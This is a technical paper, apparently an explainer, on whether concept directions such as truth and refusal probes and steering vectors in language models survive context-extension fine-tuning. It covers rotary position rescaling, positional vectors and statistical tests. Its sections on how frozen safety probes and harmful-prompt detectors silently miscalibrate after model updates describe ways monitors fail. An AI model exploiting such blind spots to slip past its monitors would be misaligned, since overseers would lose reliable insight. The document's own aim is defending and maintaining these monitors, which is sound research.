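# Whether concept directions survive context-extension fine-tuning of language models

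## What concept directions are and what context extension changes

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into long lists of numbers, its activations, and many concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. One direction may separate true statements from false ones, and another may separate requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Engineers read these concept directions to monitor what a model is processing, or push the activations along them to change how it behaves. Each direction belongs to one set of weights, but developers often continue training a model after someone has measured its directions. Context extension, which adapts a model to much longer inputs, is among the most routine kinds of further training. Training on long texts takes a lot of compute, as *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, explains, so most developers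 start with short texts and lengthen the input late in the process.

Suppose a team has a truth detector and a vector for steering the model towards truthful answers, both made for a model that accepts 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer then extends the model to 64,000 tokens, much as Olmo 3 was extended from 8,192 to 65,536. The team needs to know whether it can keep its old tools, perhaps after a small correction, or must collect labelled examples and start again. Hardly anyone has tested this directly, so much of the answer has to come from theory and from studies of other kinds of fine-tuning.

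### Reading and steering along a direction

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, carries one vector per token from layer to layer. This is the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here aₗ is the output of attention, which moves information between tokens, and mₗ is the output of a small network that works on each token separately. In LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries.

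The simplest way to find a concept direction in this stream is to subtract one average from another. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fed models of the LLaMA-2 family true and false statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and recorded the residual stream at the punctuation closing each statement (at layer 15, in the 13-billion-parameter model). With μ⁺ as the average activation on true statements and μ⁻ as the average on false ones, the difference of means is

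v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Researchers often divide v by its length to get a unit direction u = v/‖v‖ for each layer, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) does. A concept's direction can change a lot from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers in which it takes shape. The average cosine was 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A comparison of two checkpoints therefore has to use the same layer in both, or it will include rotation between layers that fine-tuning didn't cause.

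A probe is a direction w together with a threshold T. It flags an input when

w · x ≥ T

Either the difference of means or the weights from logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a classifier to labelled examples, can serve as w. These two directions may differ greatly even when both come from the same data. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a two-dimensional sketch.

Suppose every activation is t·(1, 0) + f·(1, 1), where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and f is an unrelated feature, such as the formality of the wording, that varies freely around zero. The average activations for true and false statements are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference, v = (2, 0), points in the truth direction. But v is a mediocre probe because it ranks statements by t + f, so a true statement with f = −1.5 gets a negative score. Along (1, −1), the two contributions of f cancel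 and the score is always t. A classifier trained only to separate the classes will therefore end up near (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

In the example, adding v to a false statement produces the matching true one and leaves f unchanged. Adding (1, −1) also flips t but lowers f by 1, so the model would become, say, less formal as well as more truthful.

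Some real models show the same split between reading a concept and steering it. Marks and Tegmark added difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B as it labeled statements about Spanish vocabulary true or false. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. The difference-of-means direction from the city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, even though the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. More recently, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a continuous family of directions while holding the side effects of steering fixed, and also found that the direction that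 read a concept best was not the one that steered it best. For the team in the opening case, context extension could therefore impair reading a concept without impairing steering, or the reverse.

An engineer can also remove a concept, by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along its unit direction:

x′ = x − (u · x)u

Removing a direction is a good test of whether a model uses it or merely contains it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) applied this test to a direction that separates positive from negative text. On a standard set of film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy when the direction was removed, and 36% when it was removed only at commas. Evidently the model collects the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation mark after it. It does this through attention, the part of the model that context extension alters first.

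### How rotary position encoding works

Inside each layer, attention runs in several parallel heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can look back to. The dot product of query and key is a score, and the scores, once normalised, decide how much information flows from each earlier token. Nothing in a bare dot product depends on word order. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) supplies the order by splitting each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotating every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a token at position m, pair j turns through the angle mθⱼ, where

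θⱼ = b^(−2j/d),  j = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

Here d is the size of the head (128 in LLaMA 7B), and b is a constant called the base. The score between a query at position m and a key at position n depends on position only through the distance m − n, because the rotations partly cancel.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. Pair j completes a full turn every 2π/θⱼ tokens, a span called its wavelength. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists a base of 10,000 for the first two Llama generations and 500,000 for Llama 3, which has a window of 8,192 tokens. With the higher base and a head size of 128, the fastest pair turns once in about 6 tokens and the slowest once in about 2.6 million, so the slowest pair completes only about 0.3% of a turn within the window.

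A model fails past its trained length because its slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, for example at position 40,000. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attention score fitted to stay between −1 and 1 inside a 2,048-token window could exceed 8,000 outside it. LLaMA's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from about 7 to over 1,000. Training on longer texts without changing RoPE helped very little, extending the usable window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560 after more than 10,000 steps.

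### Three ways of rescaling it

Let L be the old length, L′ the new one and s = L′/L their ratio, which is 8 in the opening case. Chen and colleagues' remedy, position interpolation, squeezes the new positions into the old range:

m → mL/L′

Token 40,000 now gets the angles that token 5,000 had before. The method adds no weights, but it reduces the spacing between neighbouring tokens to an eighth of a step. This applies to short inputs too, so the 400th token of a one-page prompt gets the angles that the 50th had before. Even a probe used only on short prompts is therefore applied to a model whose attention uses different angles. Chen and colleagues measured slightly worse perplexity, by 0.01 to 0.05, at the original length on one set of mathematical papers.

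A second method raises the base and leaves the positions alone. The aim is to slow the slowest pair by the full factor s and the fastest pair not at all. The slowest pair has a wavelength proportional to b^((d−2)/d), so the new base b′ must satisfy b′^((d−2)/d) = s · b^((d−2)/d), which gives

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

For b = 500,000, s = 8 and d = 128, the result is about 4.1 million. Practitioners tend to use a larger base. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) pairs a base of 500,000 at 8,000 tokens with 5 million at 64,000, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an extension to 64,000 tokens with a base of 8 million. Men and colleagues also derive a minimum base. They require that a query, on average, score a similar token above a random one at every distance up to the desired length, which means the sum of cos(mθⱼ) over all pairs must stay at or above zero.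 For 64,000 tokens, the minimum is 2.1 million. With a smaller base, a model can keep a low perplexity and still fail to retrieve facts from far back in the text.

The third method is YaRN, which Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, built by asking how many turns r each pair completes within the old window. A pair that turns many times tells the model about the order of nearby words, and YaRN leaves it as it was. A pair that never completes one turn gets the full slowdown. Between these extremes the method blends the two:

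θ′ⱼ = (1 − γ) θⱼ/s + γ θⱼ

For Llama models Peng and colleagues recommend γ = 0 below 1 turn, γ = 1 above 32 turns and a straight line in between. Applied to the opening case with the Llama 3 base, that rule leaves 19 of a head's 64 pairs untouched, slows 29 by the full factor of 8 and puts the other 16 somewhere in the middle. YaRN also divides all attention scores by a temperature t before normalising them, with

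√(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1

At s = 8 this multiplies every score by about 1.46, so attention concentrates more sharply on its favourite tokens, near ones included.

In practice, models combine these methods. Instella-MoE uses the larger base with YaRN. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Gemma 3 combines a larger base with position interpolation, but only in its global layers, whose attention spans the whole input. A few developers remove the position encoding instead. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tested removing RoPE altogether during extension, and that version scored 85.0 on a 64,000-token benchmark, compared with 76.9 for YaRN. "Context extension" can therefore mean changing attention in every layer, changing it in only some layers, or removing the position encoding entirely.

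### The training that follows

After rescaling, the developer trains the model further, usually still on predicting the next token but with long documents in the mix. This is the step that changes the weights. The amount of training text varies widely. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens in 400 steps, using about 1.7 billion tokens of text, and Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *From 128K to 4M*, used 1 billion. *Olmo 3* reports 800 billion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. The table lists six cases. Its figures for LongCat-Flash and Phi-4 come from *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), those for Apertus from *Apertus 1.5* (2026), and those for Mellum 2 from *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

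| Model | Context length in tokens | Extension training in tokens | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraLong-8B (Xu and colleagues) | 128K to 1M, 2M or 4M | 1 billion | YaRN |
| Llama 2 7B (Peng and colleagues) | 4K to 64K | about 1.7 billion | YaRN |
| LongCat-Flash | 8K to 32K to 128K | 100 billion | Base from 1M to 5M to 10M |
| Mellum 2 | 8K to 128K | about 117 billion | YaRN, global layers only |
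| Apertus 1.5 | Phases at 32K, 65K, 131K and 262K | 50 to 63 billion per phase | Final base 4M, scaling factor 32 |
| Phi-4 | 4K to 16K | 250 billion | Base of 250K |

Mellum 2, a 12-billion-parameter model with a strong focus on code, is one example of context extension. Its developers started from a model trained with a context length of 8,192 tokens and applied YaRN to the global layers only. In their trials, this setup scored 0.64 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic long-text tasks, compared with 0.52 for a larger RoPE base in all layers and 0.33 for unchanged RoPE. They then trained at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the pre-training rate. After 30 billion tokens, the scores were within about one percentage point of their final values. Training continued to 117 billion tokens, mainly to stabilise the router, which sends each token to one of several specialised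 sub-networks.

Context extension can change the training data as well as the rotary settings. The Mellum 2 mix combined a rebalanced version of the final pre-training data with transcripts of AI agents at work, a kind of data developers normally use to turn a base model into an assistant. Instella-MoE's developers added a second stage to recover mathematics, coding and reasoning skills that can decline during the first. Most mixes keep a large share of short text, 70 to 75% according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, which should keep the model's behaviour on short inputs close to what it was. But if a refusal direction moved during a run like Mellum 2's, the agent transcripts would be as plausible a cause as the new rotary angles.

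Developers also extend context at different stages of training. *Olmo 3* notes that Llama 3.1 got its long context before mid-training (a late phase on selected high-quality data), Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 after it, and GLM 4.5 only after supervised fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues extended a finished assistant, then trained it on 100,000 short instruction examples. To test whether concept directions survive extension, it is useful to compare an extension pair, meaning two checkpoints of one model from just before and just after the extension. Two public releases are seldom an extension pair, because other training usually happens between them.

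### Four possible outcomes

The old direction can fare in four ways, and each calls for a different response from the team.

**The direction is unchanged.** The activations for true and false statements are where they were before fine-tuning. The old probe gives the same scores and the old steering vector has the same effect, so the team doesn't need to change either.

**The direction holds, but the threshold or scale it needs changes.** In the two-dimensional example, suppose that extension adds (1.5, 0) to every activation. True statements still score above false ones with the same f, and the difference of means is still (2, 0), but a threshold of zero now classifies the average false statement as true. If all activations instead doubled in size, the ranking would still hold, but the steering vector would push only half as far as it should. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes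 Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports this pattern in detectors of harmful prompts that were kept unchanged across public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons, so a team that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem. A few of the updates changed RoPE settings, along with whatever else went into the new release. Resetting the threshold or rescaling the vector fixes this kind of failure and takes little work.

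**The direction rotates, but the concept stays linearly readable.** Truth might now lie along (0.6, 0.8) instead of (1, 0). The old probe loses accuracy, but a new one trained on fresh activations does as well as the old one did before. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports something close to this after light fine-tuning of two small assistants, where retrained probes recovered most of the performance that frozen ones had lost. When this happens, a team using the old direction has to estimate it again or fit a map from the old activations to the new ones.

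**The concept is no longer linearly readable.** Suppose true statements moved to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With equal numbers at each point, the two class averages coincide, so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates the classes. Re-estimating a direction would not help, though a more flexible classifier could still tell the classes apart. No linear probe could distinguish this case from complete erasure of the concept.

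One of the team's two tools can fail after extension while the other still works. If, in the original example, extension leaves truth along (1, 0) but turns the unrelated feature f, formality, from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the difference of means stays at (2, 0) and steering with it works as before. The best probe, however, rotates 90 degrees, from (1, −1) to (1, 1). The old probe's score becomes t + 2f, which is mostly noise whenever f is large. Someone who looked only at probe weights would report that truth had rotated, when only formality had.

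Context extension changes both the model and the length of input it can accept, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. If the old probe gives wrong results on a 50,000-token contract in the extended model, the cause could be the new weights, the new rotary angles, or the length of the input, which is six times the old model's limit. Running the same short statements through the original and extended models isolates the change of model. To isolate length, the team would estimate a direction in the extended model on short texts and then test it in that same model on long ones. A direction can pass the first test and fail the second, since long inputs may shift activations even when the weights are unchanged.

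## What the mathematics of rotary rescaling predicts

Context extension starts with rotary rescaling, which changes what a model computes before any training changes its weights. The equations for this step show that new rotary angles cannot by themselves turn the axes of the residual stream, although they can still move a concept direction within those axes. The training that follows is harder to predict, but it starts from weights that already work, which limits what it is likely to do.

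### Where the rotation acts

An attention head at position t copies information from each token i, up to and including t itself, in proportion to a weight αₜᵢ. Leaving normalisation aside, it adds the following to the residual stream:

oₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ W_O W_V xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the residual-stream vector of token i, the matrix W_V picks out what the head copies from it, and W_O writes the copy back into the stream. RoPE enters only through the weights:

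αₜᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qₜᵀ Rₜ₋ᵢ kᵢ / √d)

Here Rₜ₋ᵢ is the rotation for the distance t − i, and the softmax makes the weights sum to 1. The model uses the rotated queries and keys only to compute the product inside the softmax, which is a single number, and never writes them to the stream. The token embeddings, W_V, W_O and the MLPs (the small networks that work on each token separately) contain no rotary term. New angles therefore change how much a head copies from each token, but not the direction in which it writes a given copy to the stream.

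The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the rotary angles, and its activations stay identical at every layer after rescaling. This shows that rescaling does not rotate the axes of the residual stream, since such a rotation would have changed this token's activations too.

A concept direction can still move even if the weights don't change. Suppose two heads build the truth direction, one contributing (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), so that their sum points at 45 degrees. If the new angles halve what the second head copies from the relevant token, the sum becomes (1, 0.5) and points at about 27 degrees, a turn of 18 degrees. If both contributions were halved, the sum would shrink but keep its direction. The turn also changes the inputs to later layers, so it can grow with depth.

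In *LongReD*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in Llama 3 8B while studying why extended models get worse at short tasks. They ran the same 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens through the original model and through copies with a larger base, and took the cosine between the two residual-stream vectors for each token. Before training on long texts, the average cosine was 0.92 with a base of 20 million, 0.83 with 100 million, and 0.76 in an instruction-tuned version with 280 million. Training on long texts partly reversed the change, raising the averages to 0.95, 0.94 and 0.91.

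A random rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space would have left an average cosine near zero, so the axes were not scrambled wholesale. The cosines are much weaker evidence that any single concept direction survived. Activations share a large common component that raises the cosine, and even at 0.95, the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is about 31% of its length. A change of that size could include a large rotation of a truth direction. The measured cosines are still better evidence than the paper's theorem on how far a larger base can move attention scores, because the theorem gives only an upper bound, which stays above zero even when the two bases are equal.

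### Why training is unlikely to change the axes

A transformer's design does not fix the axes of its residual stream. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by any rotation Q, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of Q, turns each concept direction v into Qv but leaves the model's outputs the same, once the scaling factors in the normalisation layers have been folded into the neighbouring matrices. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained from different random starts to share axes, and a truth direction from one would be useless in the other.

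An extension pair is different because both checkpoints come from the same weights. To rotate the axes, training would have to rotate the embeddings, every attention head and every MLP together. That would not lower the loss, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The skip connections also tie the layers together, because each layer adds its output to a shared running sum. If layer 5 began to encode truth along a new axis, every later layer that uses truth would read the wrong value until it adapted too.

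The usual training is also short and uses a low learning rate. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for about 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ in their smaller models, and the choice of training examples made little difference. They suggest that the model is only adapting to the new window, not acquiring new knowledge. One of the *LongReD* experiments is consistent with this. Dong and colleagues trained only the attention blocks of an extended Llama 3 8B, reasoning that new rotary settings don't affect the knowledge in the MLPs. That model scored 85.9 on RULER, compared with 82.8 for one trained in full, and it also did better on every group of short tasks. Extension can evidently work without changing the MLPs, and unchanged MLPs still read the old directions.

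This argument is not a proof. It makes a joint rotation of all concept directions unlikely, but one can still rotate while the others stay fixed. It also applies better to a run of 1,000 steps than to one of 800 billion tokens, which gives the weights far more time to drift. And skip connections may hold the directions in place less firmly than they seem to, because what a layer adds can outweigh what was there before. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found that in GPT-2 the average length of the residual-stream vectors grows more than a hundredfold over the layers, and that the vectors entering the first layer are nearly at right angles to those leaving it.

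### Two tokens, 100 positions apart

How much the attention weights change depends on the rescaling method and on which pairs a head uses. This example uses a head of size 128 with a base of 10,000 and a window of 4,096 tokens, as in Llama 2, and extends the window by a factor of 8. Before rescaling, the angle for two tokens 100 positions apart is 100 × 1 = 100 radians in the fastest pair and 100 × 10,000^(−126/128) = 0.0115 radians in the slowest. Position interpolation divides every angle by 8. Changing the base means raising it to b′ = 10,000 × 8^(128/126), or about 82,700. The YaRN column uses the thresholds Peng and colleagues recommend.

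| Pair j | Original angle (radians) | Position interpolation | Base of 82,700 | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 100 | 12.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 10 | 1.25 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 48 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.021 | 0.0125 |
| 63 (slowest) | 0.0115 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

If a query and key point the same way within a pair, the pair contributes to the score in proportion to the cosine of its angle. For the slowest pair, that cosine changes by less than 0.01% under any of the methods, although the angle shrinks by a factor of 8. But the cosine for pair 32 rises from 0.54 to between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the method, so all of the methods change attention somewhat at this distance.

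Position interpolation affects heads that select tokens by position more drastically. For the same query and key, the new score at distance s equals the old score at distance s/8. If a head's score used to peak one token back, it will now peak eight tokens back, at least until training corrects this.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports one such head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which attends to the previous token regardless of its meaning, and others that attend only to the current token. These heads rely mostly on the fastest pairs. In the paper's construction of the previous-token pattern, every token has the same key, and each query is that key rotated by the angle for one token. In the fastest pair, the previous token then contributes 1 and its two neighbours 0.54. After position interpolation by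 8, the previous token contributes 0.64, the token before it 0.73, and the token eight back 1. YaRN and the larger base leave the fastest pair unchanged, so the head keeps working.

### Which concepts are most exposed on short texts

Heads that match tokens by content seem to depend on slow pairs. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each pair's component of the queries and keys in Gemma 7B, over ten Shakespeare quotations. The slow pairs had by far the longest components at every layer, while the fast ones mattered mainly in the first and last layers. This is probably because a slow pair barely rotates over a few hundred tokens, so a head can use it to compare meanings with little effect from distance. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, 2025) tested the link causally, using tasks that depended purely on position or purely on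 content, and found that the models' performance could be controlled by changing which frequencies the heads could use. The split between pairs is not complete, though, since one head in Gemma 7B uses fast and slow pairs together to attend to an apostrophe only when it is the previous token.

On short texts, then, heads that work by position are the most exposed to position interpolation, and heads that work by content are fairly safe under any method. For concepts, this suggests a ranking (an inference, since these studies did not track concept directions):

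- Concepts that single words carry should move least. The positive sentiment of "delightful" needs no help from attention, because the embedding and the MLPs can supply it.
- Truth in statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" should be in between. The model has to assemble names that span several tokens, which takes positional heads, and then bring the city's name to the end of the sentence.
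- Concepts that depend on word order should move most. In "not delightful", some head has to carry the "not" to the word after it.

YaRN's temperature complicates this ranking because it sharpens attention in every head, even one that uses only the slowest pairs. If a head scores one token at 2 and another at 0, multiplying both scores by 1.46 raises the first token's weight from 0.88 to 0.95. A concept that a head gathers from several weakly attended tokens would lose some strength.

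Measurements of attention support the ordering of the methods. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared average attention patterns in Llama 2 7B before and after each kind of rescaling, at 2,048 tokens, well inside the original window. The difference was 1.29 for position interpolation, 0.06 for a larger base and 0.05 for YaRN. Only the ranking is safe to use, because the measure is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which normally cannot exceed 1. The paper's conclusion that YaRN and the larger base do not affect attention within the original window is too strong, because an average over many texts can stay the same while a head attends to different words in each.

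Peng and colleagues extended the context window of LLaMA 7B by a factor of 16 and tested it on MMLU, an exam of short multiple-choice questions on which guessing gives 25%. The original model scored 35.7%. After 400 steps of training, the position-interpolated model scored 25.9%, the one with a larger base 27.7% and the YaRN model 30.0%. The larger base did only slightly better than position interpolation, even though it changes average attention far less.

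### The part of an activation that encodes position

Part of what rescaling changes has nothing to do with what a text means. Averaging the activations at position t over many unrelated texts cancels the content and leaves whatever the position itself contributes. Song and Zhong introduced this way of splitting activations, and Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, applied it to context windows. With hₜˢ as the activation at position t in text s, and N texts in all, they define

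pₜ = (1/N) Σₛ hₜˢ  and  cₜˢ = hₜˢ − pₜ

Dong and colleagues call pₜ the positional vector and cₜˢ the semantic vector. Their main experiments used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained six variants of it on a further 50 billion tokens each, with a window of 2,048 tokens. Two variants used RoPE, one used ALiBi, and three had no position encoding. In three of the six, each token could attend only to a limited number of recent tokens.

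Positional vectors originate at the first few tokens. After one layer, only about the first four positions had distinct vectors. Attention then passed this information to later positions, so several layers later every position had a distinct vector. In the variant with RoPE and full attention, removing what distinguishes the first four positions from the average raised perplexity from 6.06 to over 1,000. Doing the same to positions 4 to 256 raised it only to 6.11. The first four positions were just as critical in Llama 3 8B.

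The most important result for concept directions is that, after context extension, the model reused its old positional vectors, spread over more tokens. The team extended the window with Dynamic NTK, which raises the base when an input exceeds the window and requires no training. They then matched each positional vector in the extended model to the most similar one in the original. The sequence of positional vectors stretched by a factor of 2.05 when the window doubled and by 3.75 when it quadrupled.

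This experiment did not test trained extension, and Dynamic NTK changes nothing for inputs that fit the old window. But most extended models use their new rotary settings at every length. If the same stretching happens in those models, with a factor of 8, a short prompt would use only about the first eighth of the positional vectors it used before.

An experiment in *LongReD* weakly suggests that something like this happens in trained models. Dong and colleagues trained extended models to reproduce the original model's activations on a set of texts. The model scored 85.0 on RULER when these texts were 1,024 tokens long, but only 75.5 when they were 8,192 tokens long, the full original window. In the second case, its positional vectors also showed a clear break where the original window ended. Preserving the original positional vectors apparently interfered with stretching them.

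### Why a shared offset cancels, and when it does not

The earlier example in which extension added (1.5, 0) to every activation is one case of a general rule. If every prompt's activation shifts by the same offset δ at the position where a team reads it, the difference of means becomes

v′ = (μ⁺ + δ) − (μ⁻ + δ) = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = v

The old steering vector is therefore still the right one, but a probe's score becomes

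w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ

Every score shifts by w · δ, but the threshold T stays the same. Suppose that before the shift, the two classes average +1 and −1 along a unit direction w, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class and a threshold of 0. The probe then wrongly flags 2.3% of negatives. If δ has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with w, all scores rise by 0.6, the negatives average −0.4, and the probe flags 21% of them. The AUROC stays at 0.998; it also barely changed in Shire and Kim's detectors. A newly fitted logistic regression would recover the same w, with a threshold of 0.6.

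An offset of this size is plausible for Llama 2. By Song and Zhong's measure, the positional part made up 7 to 21% of the activations after they subtracted the overall average, so if activations are about 20 units long, an offset of 2 is in range. The positional part's average cosine with the part that encodes a text's content was 0.19 to 0.32, depending on the dataset. In GPT-2 the positional part was far larger, at 76 to 84%, but its cosine with content was only 0.04 to 0.05. These cosines may not hold for a truth direction, since the average content of a text is not the same as its truth.

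Positional vectors don't cancel in the difference of means when the two classes of prompts have different average lengths. Let the concept lie along the first axis, with v = (2, 0), and let the positional vector at position t be (0, 0.05t). If the positive prompts end at position 10 on average and the negative ones at position 30, the measured difference of means is (2, −1), which is 27 degrees away from the concept. After extension by a factor of 8, the positional vectors grow an eighth as fast, and the measured difference is (2, −0.125), which is only 4 degrees away. Comparing the two measurements would show a rotation of 23 degrees even though the concept direction had not changed. This can easily happen with refusal if the harmful requests in a dataset are shorter than the harmless ones.

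The cancellation also fails when the offset depends on the concept. With separate offsets δ⁺ and δ⁻ for the two classes, the new difference is v + δ⁺ − δ⁻. If δ⁺ is (0, 0.5) and δ⁻ is (0, −0.5), v changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1), a real rotation of 27 degrees. Weakened negation heads could produce this in a dataset where most false statements contain "not". Even an offset that starts out the same for both classes may not stay the same, because normalisation and the MLPs are nonlinear. For example, it can activate an MLP unit for one class and not for the other. The cancellation is exact only at the layer where the offset enters, and approximate in later layers.

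### Predictions to test

Separating the effects of rescaling from those of training requires comparing three models: the original, a copy with the new rotary settings but no further training, and the fully extended model. The argument so far predicts the following on short texts.

1. In the untrained copy, the first token's activations match the original's exactly at every layer. In a model that rescales only its global layers, as Mellum 2 does, all activations below the first global layer match too. Any difference points to a bug.
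2. With classes matched for length, the difference of means moves more in an untrained copy that uses position interpolation than in one that uses YaRN or a larger base. Light training on long texts moves it back towards the original.
3. Fixed thresholds fail before rankings do. For a given probe, the shift in its scores is close to w · δ, where δ is the average change in activations on ordinary unlabelled text at the same positions.
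4. The direction separating "good" from "bad" moves less than the one separating "not bad" from "not good".
5. Where the classes differ in length, part of the apparent rotation disappears once the prompts have been matched for length.
6. The linear map that best carries the original's activations to those of the extended model is close to the identity plus an offset. If the best map turned out to be a large rotation that carried most concepts along with it, the argument from shared starting weights would be wrong.

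## How to tell a rotated direction from a noisy estimate

Suppose the team from the opening case measures its truth direction again after extension. It runs 128 true and 128 false statements through the extended model, subtracts the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones, and gets a direction at 63 degrees to the old one (a cosine of 0.45). Sampling error makes the old direction look more out of date than it is. Each average covers only 128 activations, and small errors in each of 4,096 dimensions add up to a long vector. In the example worked out below, the true angle is only 26 degrees, and noise accounts for the rest.

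### What each measurement can show

The cosine is the simplest measurement, since it needs only the two directions. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, about 0.016 for d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.45 is almost 29 standard deviations above 0, so the old and new directions certainly have something in common. But even unrelated concepts can have cosines well above 0.016, because activations vary mostly along a small share of the available directions. The cosine between the old truth direction and, say, the new sentiment direction is therefore a more demanding baseline than random directions.

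A frozen probe shows whether the old monitor still works, but its accuracy alone can't distinguish a constant shift in the scores from a weaker signal. Varshney (2026) simulated both problems in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy that a retrained probe regained after a large shift, but only 37% after the signal had weakened to 0.3 of its strength. Regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same inputs distinguishes the two problems, because a constant shift leaves the slope at 1 and a weaker signal lowers it.

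A retrained probe shows whether the concept is still linearly readable. The team has to test it on new statements, because a linear probe with more dimensions than training examples can fit almost any labels. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would mention a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Every probe had a perfect AUROC on its training examples, but only 0.61 to 0.70 on new questions from GPQA, a hard science benchmark. If the retrained probe does well on new statements and the frozen probe does badly even with a new threshold, the best direction for reading the concept has changed.

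Steering shows whether a direction still affects what the model does. A fair test compares the old vector with a newly estimated one, both in the extended model, because models differ in how strongly they respond to steering. Nguyen and colleagues also built vectors that make a model more likely to mention the hint. In Gemma-3 12B, these raised the share of answers that mentioned it by 26 percentage points on MMLU and 6 on GPQA, but in Gemma-3 4B they had almost no effect. Vectors from other datasets or other kinds of hint often worked about as well as those made for the specific test. So if the old truth vector has little effect in the extended model, the team can't attribute that to the vector until a new one has worked better.

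The team should scale both vectors to the same length relative to the extended model's activations and test them at several strengths. In Varshney's steering runs on a small Qwen model, a refusal vector as long as the activation itself made the model refuse almost all harmless requests. A vector four times as long produced no refusals, possibly because the output had turned to nonsense. A comparison at only one strength could fall on either side of such a sharp change. A random vector of the same length is a useful control, since adding any large enough vector can change behaviour.

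### The noise ceiling

How similar should two estimates be if nothing has moved? Let S be the covariance of the activations within a class, the same for both classes, and let tr(S) be the sum of the variances over all dimensions. An average over n examples misses the true class average by a random error with an expected squared length of tr(S)/n. The difference between two such averages has twice that. Two estimates of v from separate sets of statements are therefore

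v₁ = v + e₁  and  v₂ = v + e₂,  with E‖e₁‖² = E‖e₂‖² = 2 tr(S)/n

The errors are independent and average to zero, so they drop out of the expected dot product. They don't drop out of the lengths:

E[v₁ · v₂] = ‖v‖²

E‖v₁‖² = E‖v₂‖² = ‖v‖² + 2 tr(S)/n

The expected cosine is approximately the first quantity divided by the second:

r ≈ ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + 2 tr(S)/n)

The noise ceiling is the cosine similarity expected between two independent estimates of the same direction in the same model. Suppose that the concept vector v has squared length ‖v‖² = 64 and that each of the 4,096 dimensions has a variance of 1, so tr(S) = 4,096. With n = 128, the error in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.125, but the errors across all coordinates add 64 to the estimate's squared length, which is as much as v contributes. The ceiling is therefore 0.50, so two estimates will be about 60 degrees apart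 even though the direction hasn't changed. With n = 1,024, the ceiling rises to 0.89.

Both noisy estimates would still make excellent probes. At n = 128, each has an expected cosine of about 0.71 with the true direction. If the variation is the same in all directions, classes that are 8 standard deviations apart along the true direction are 5.7 apart along each estimate, which is enough for an accuracy of about 99.8%. Two probes can therefore classify almost perfectly even when the angle between them is 60 degrees.

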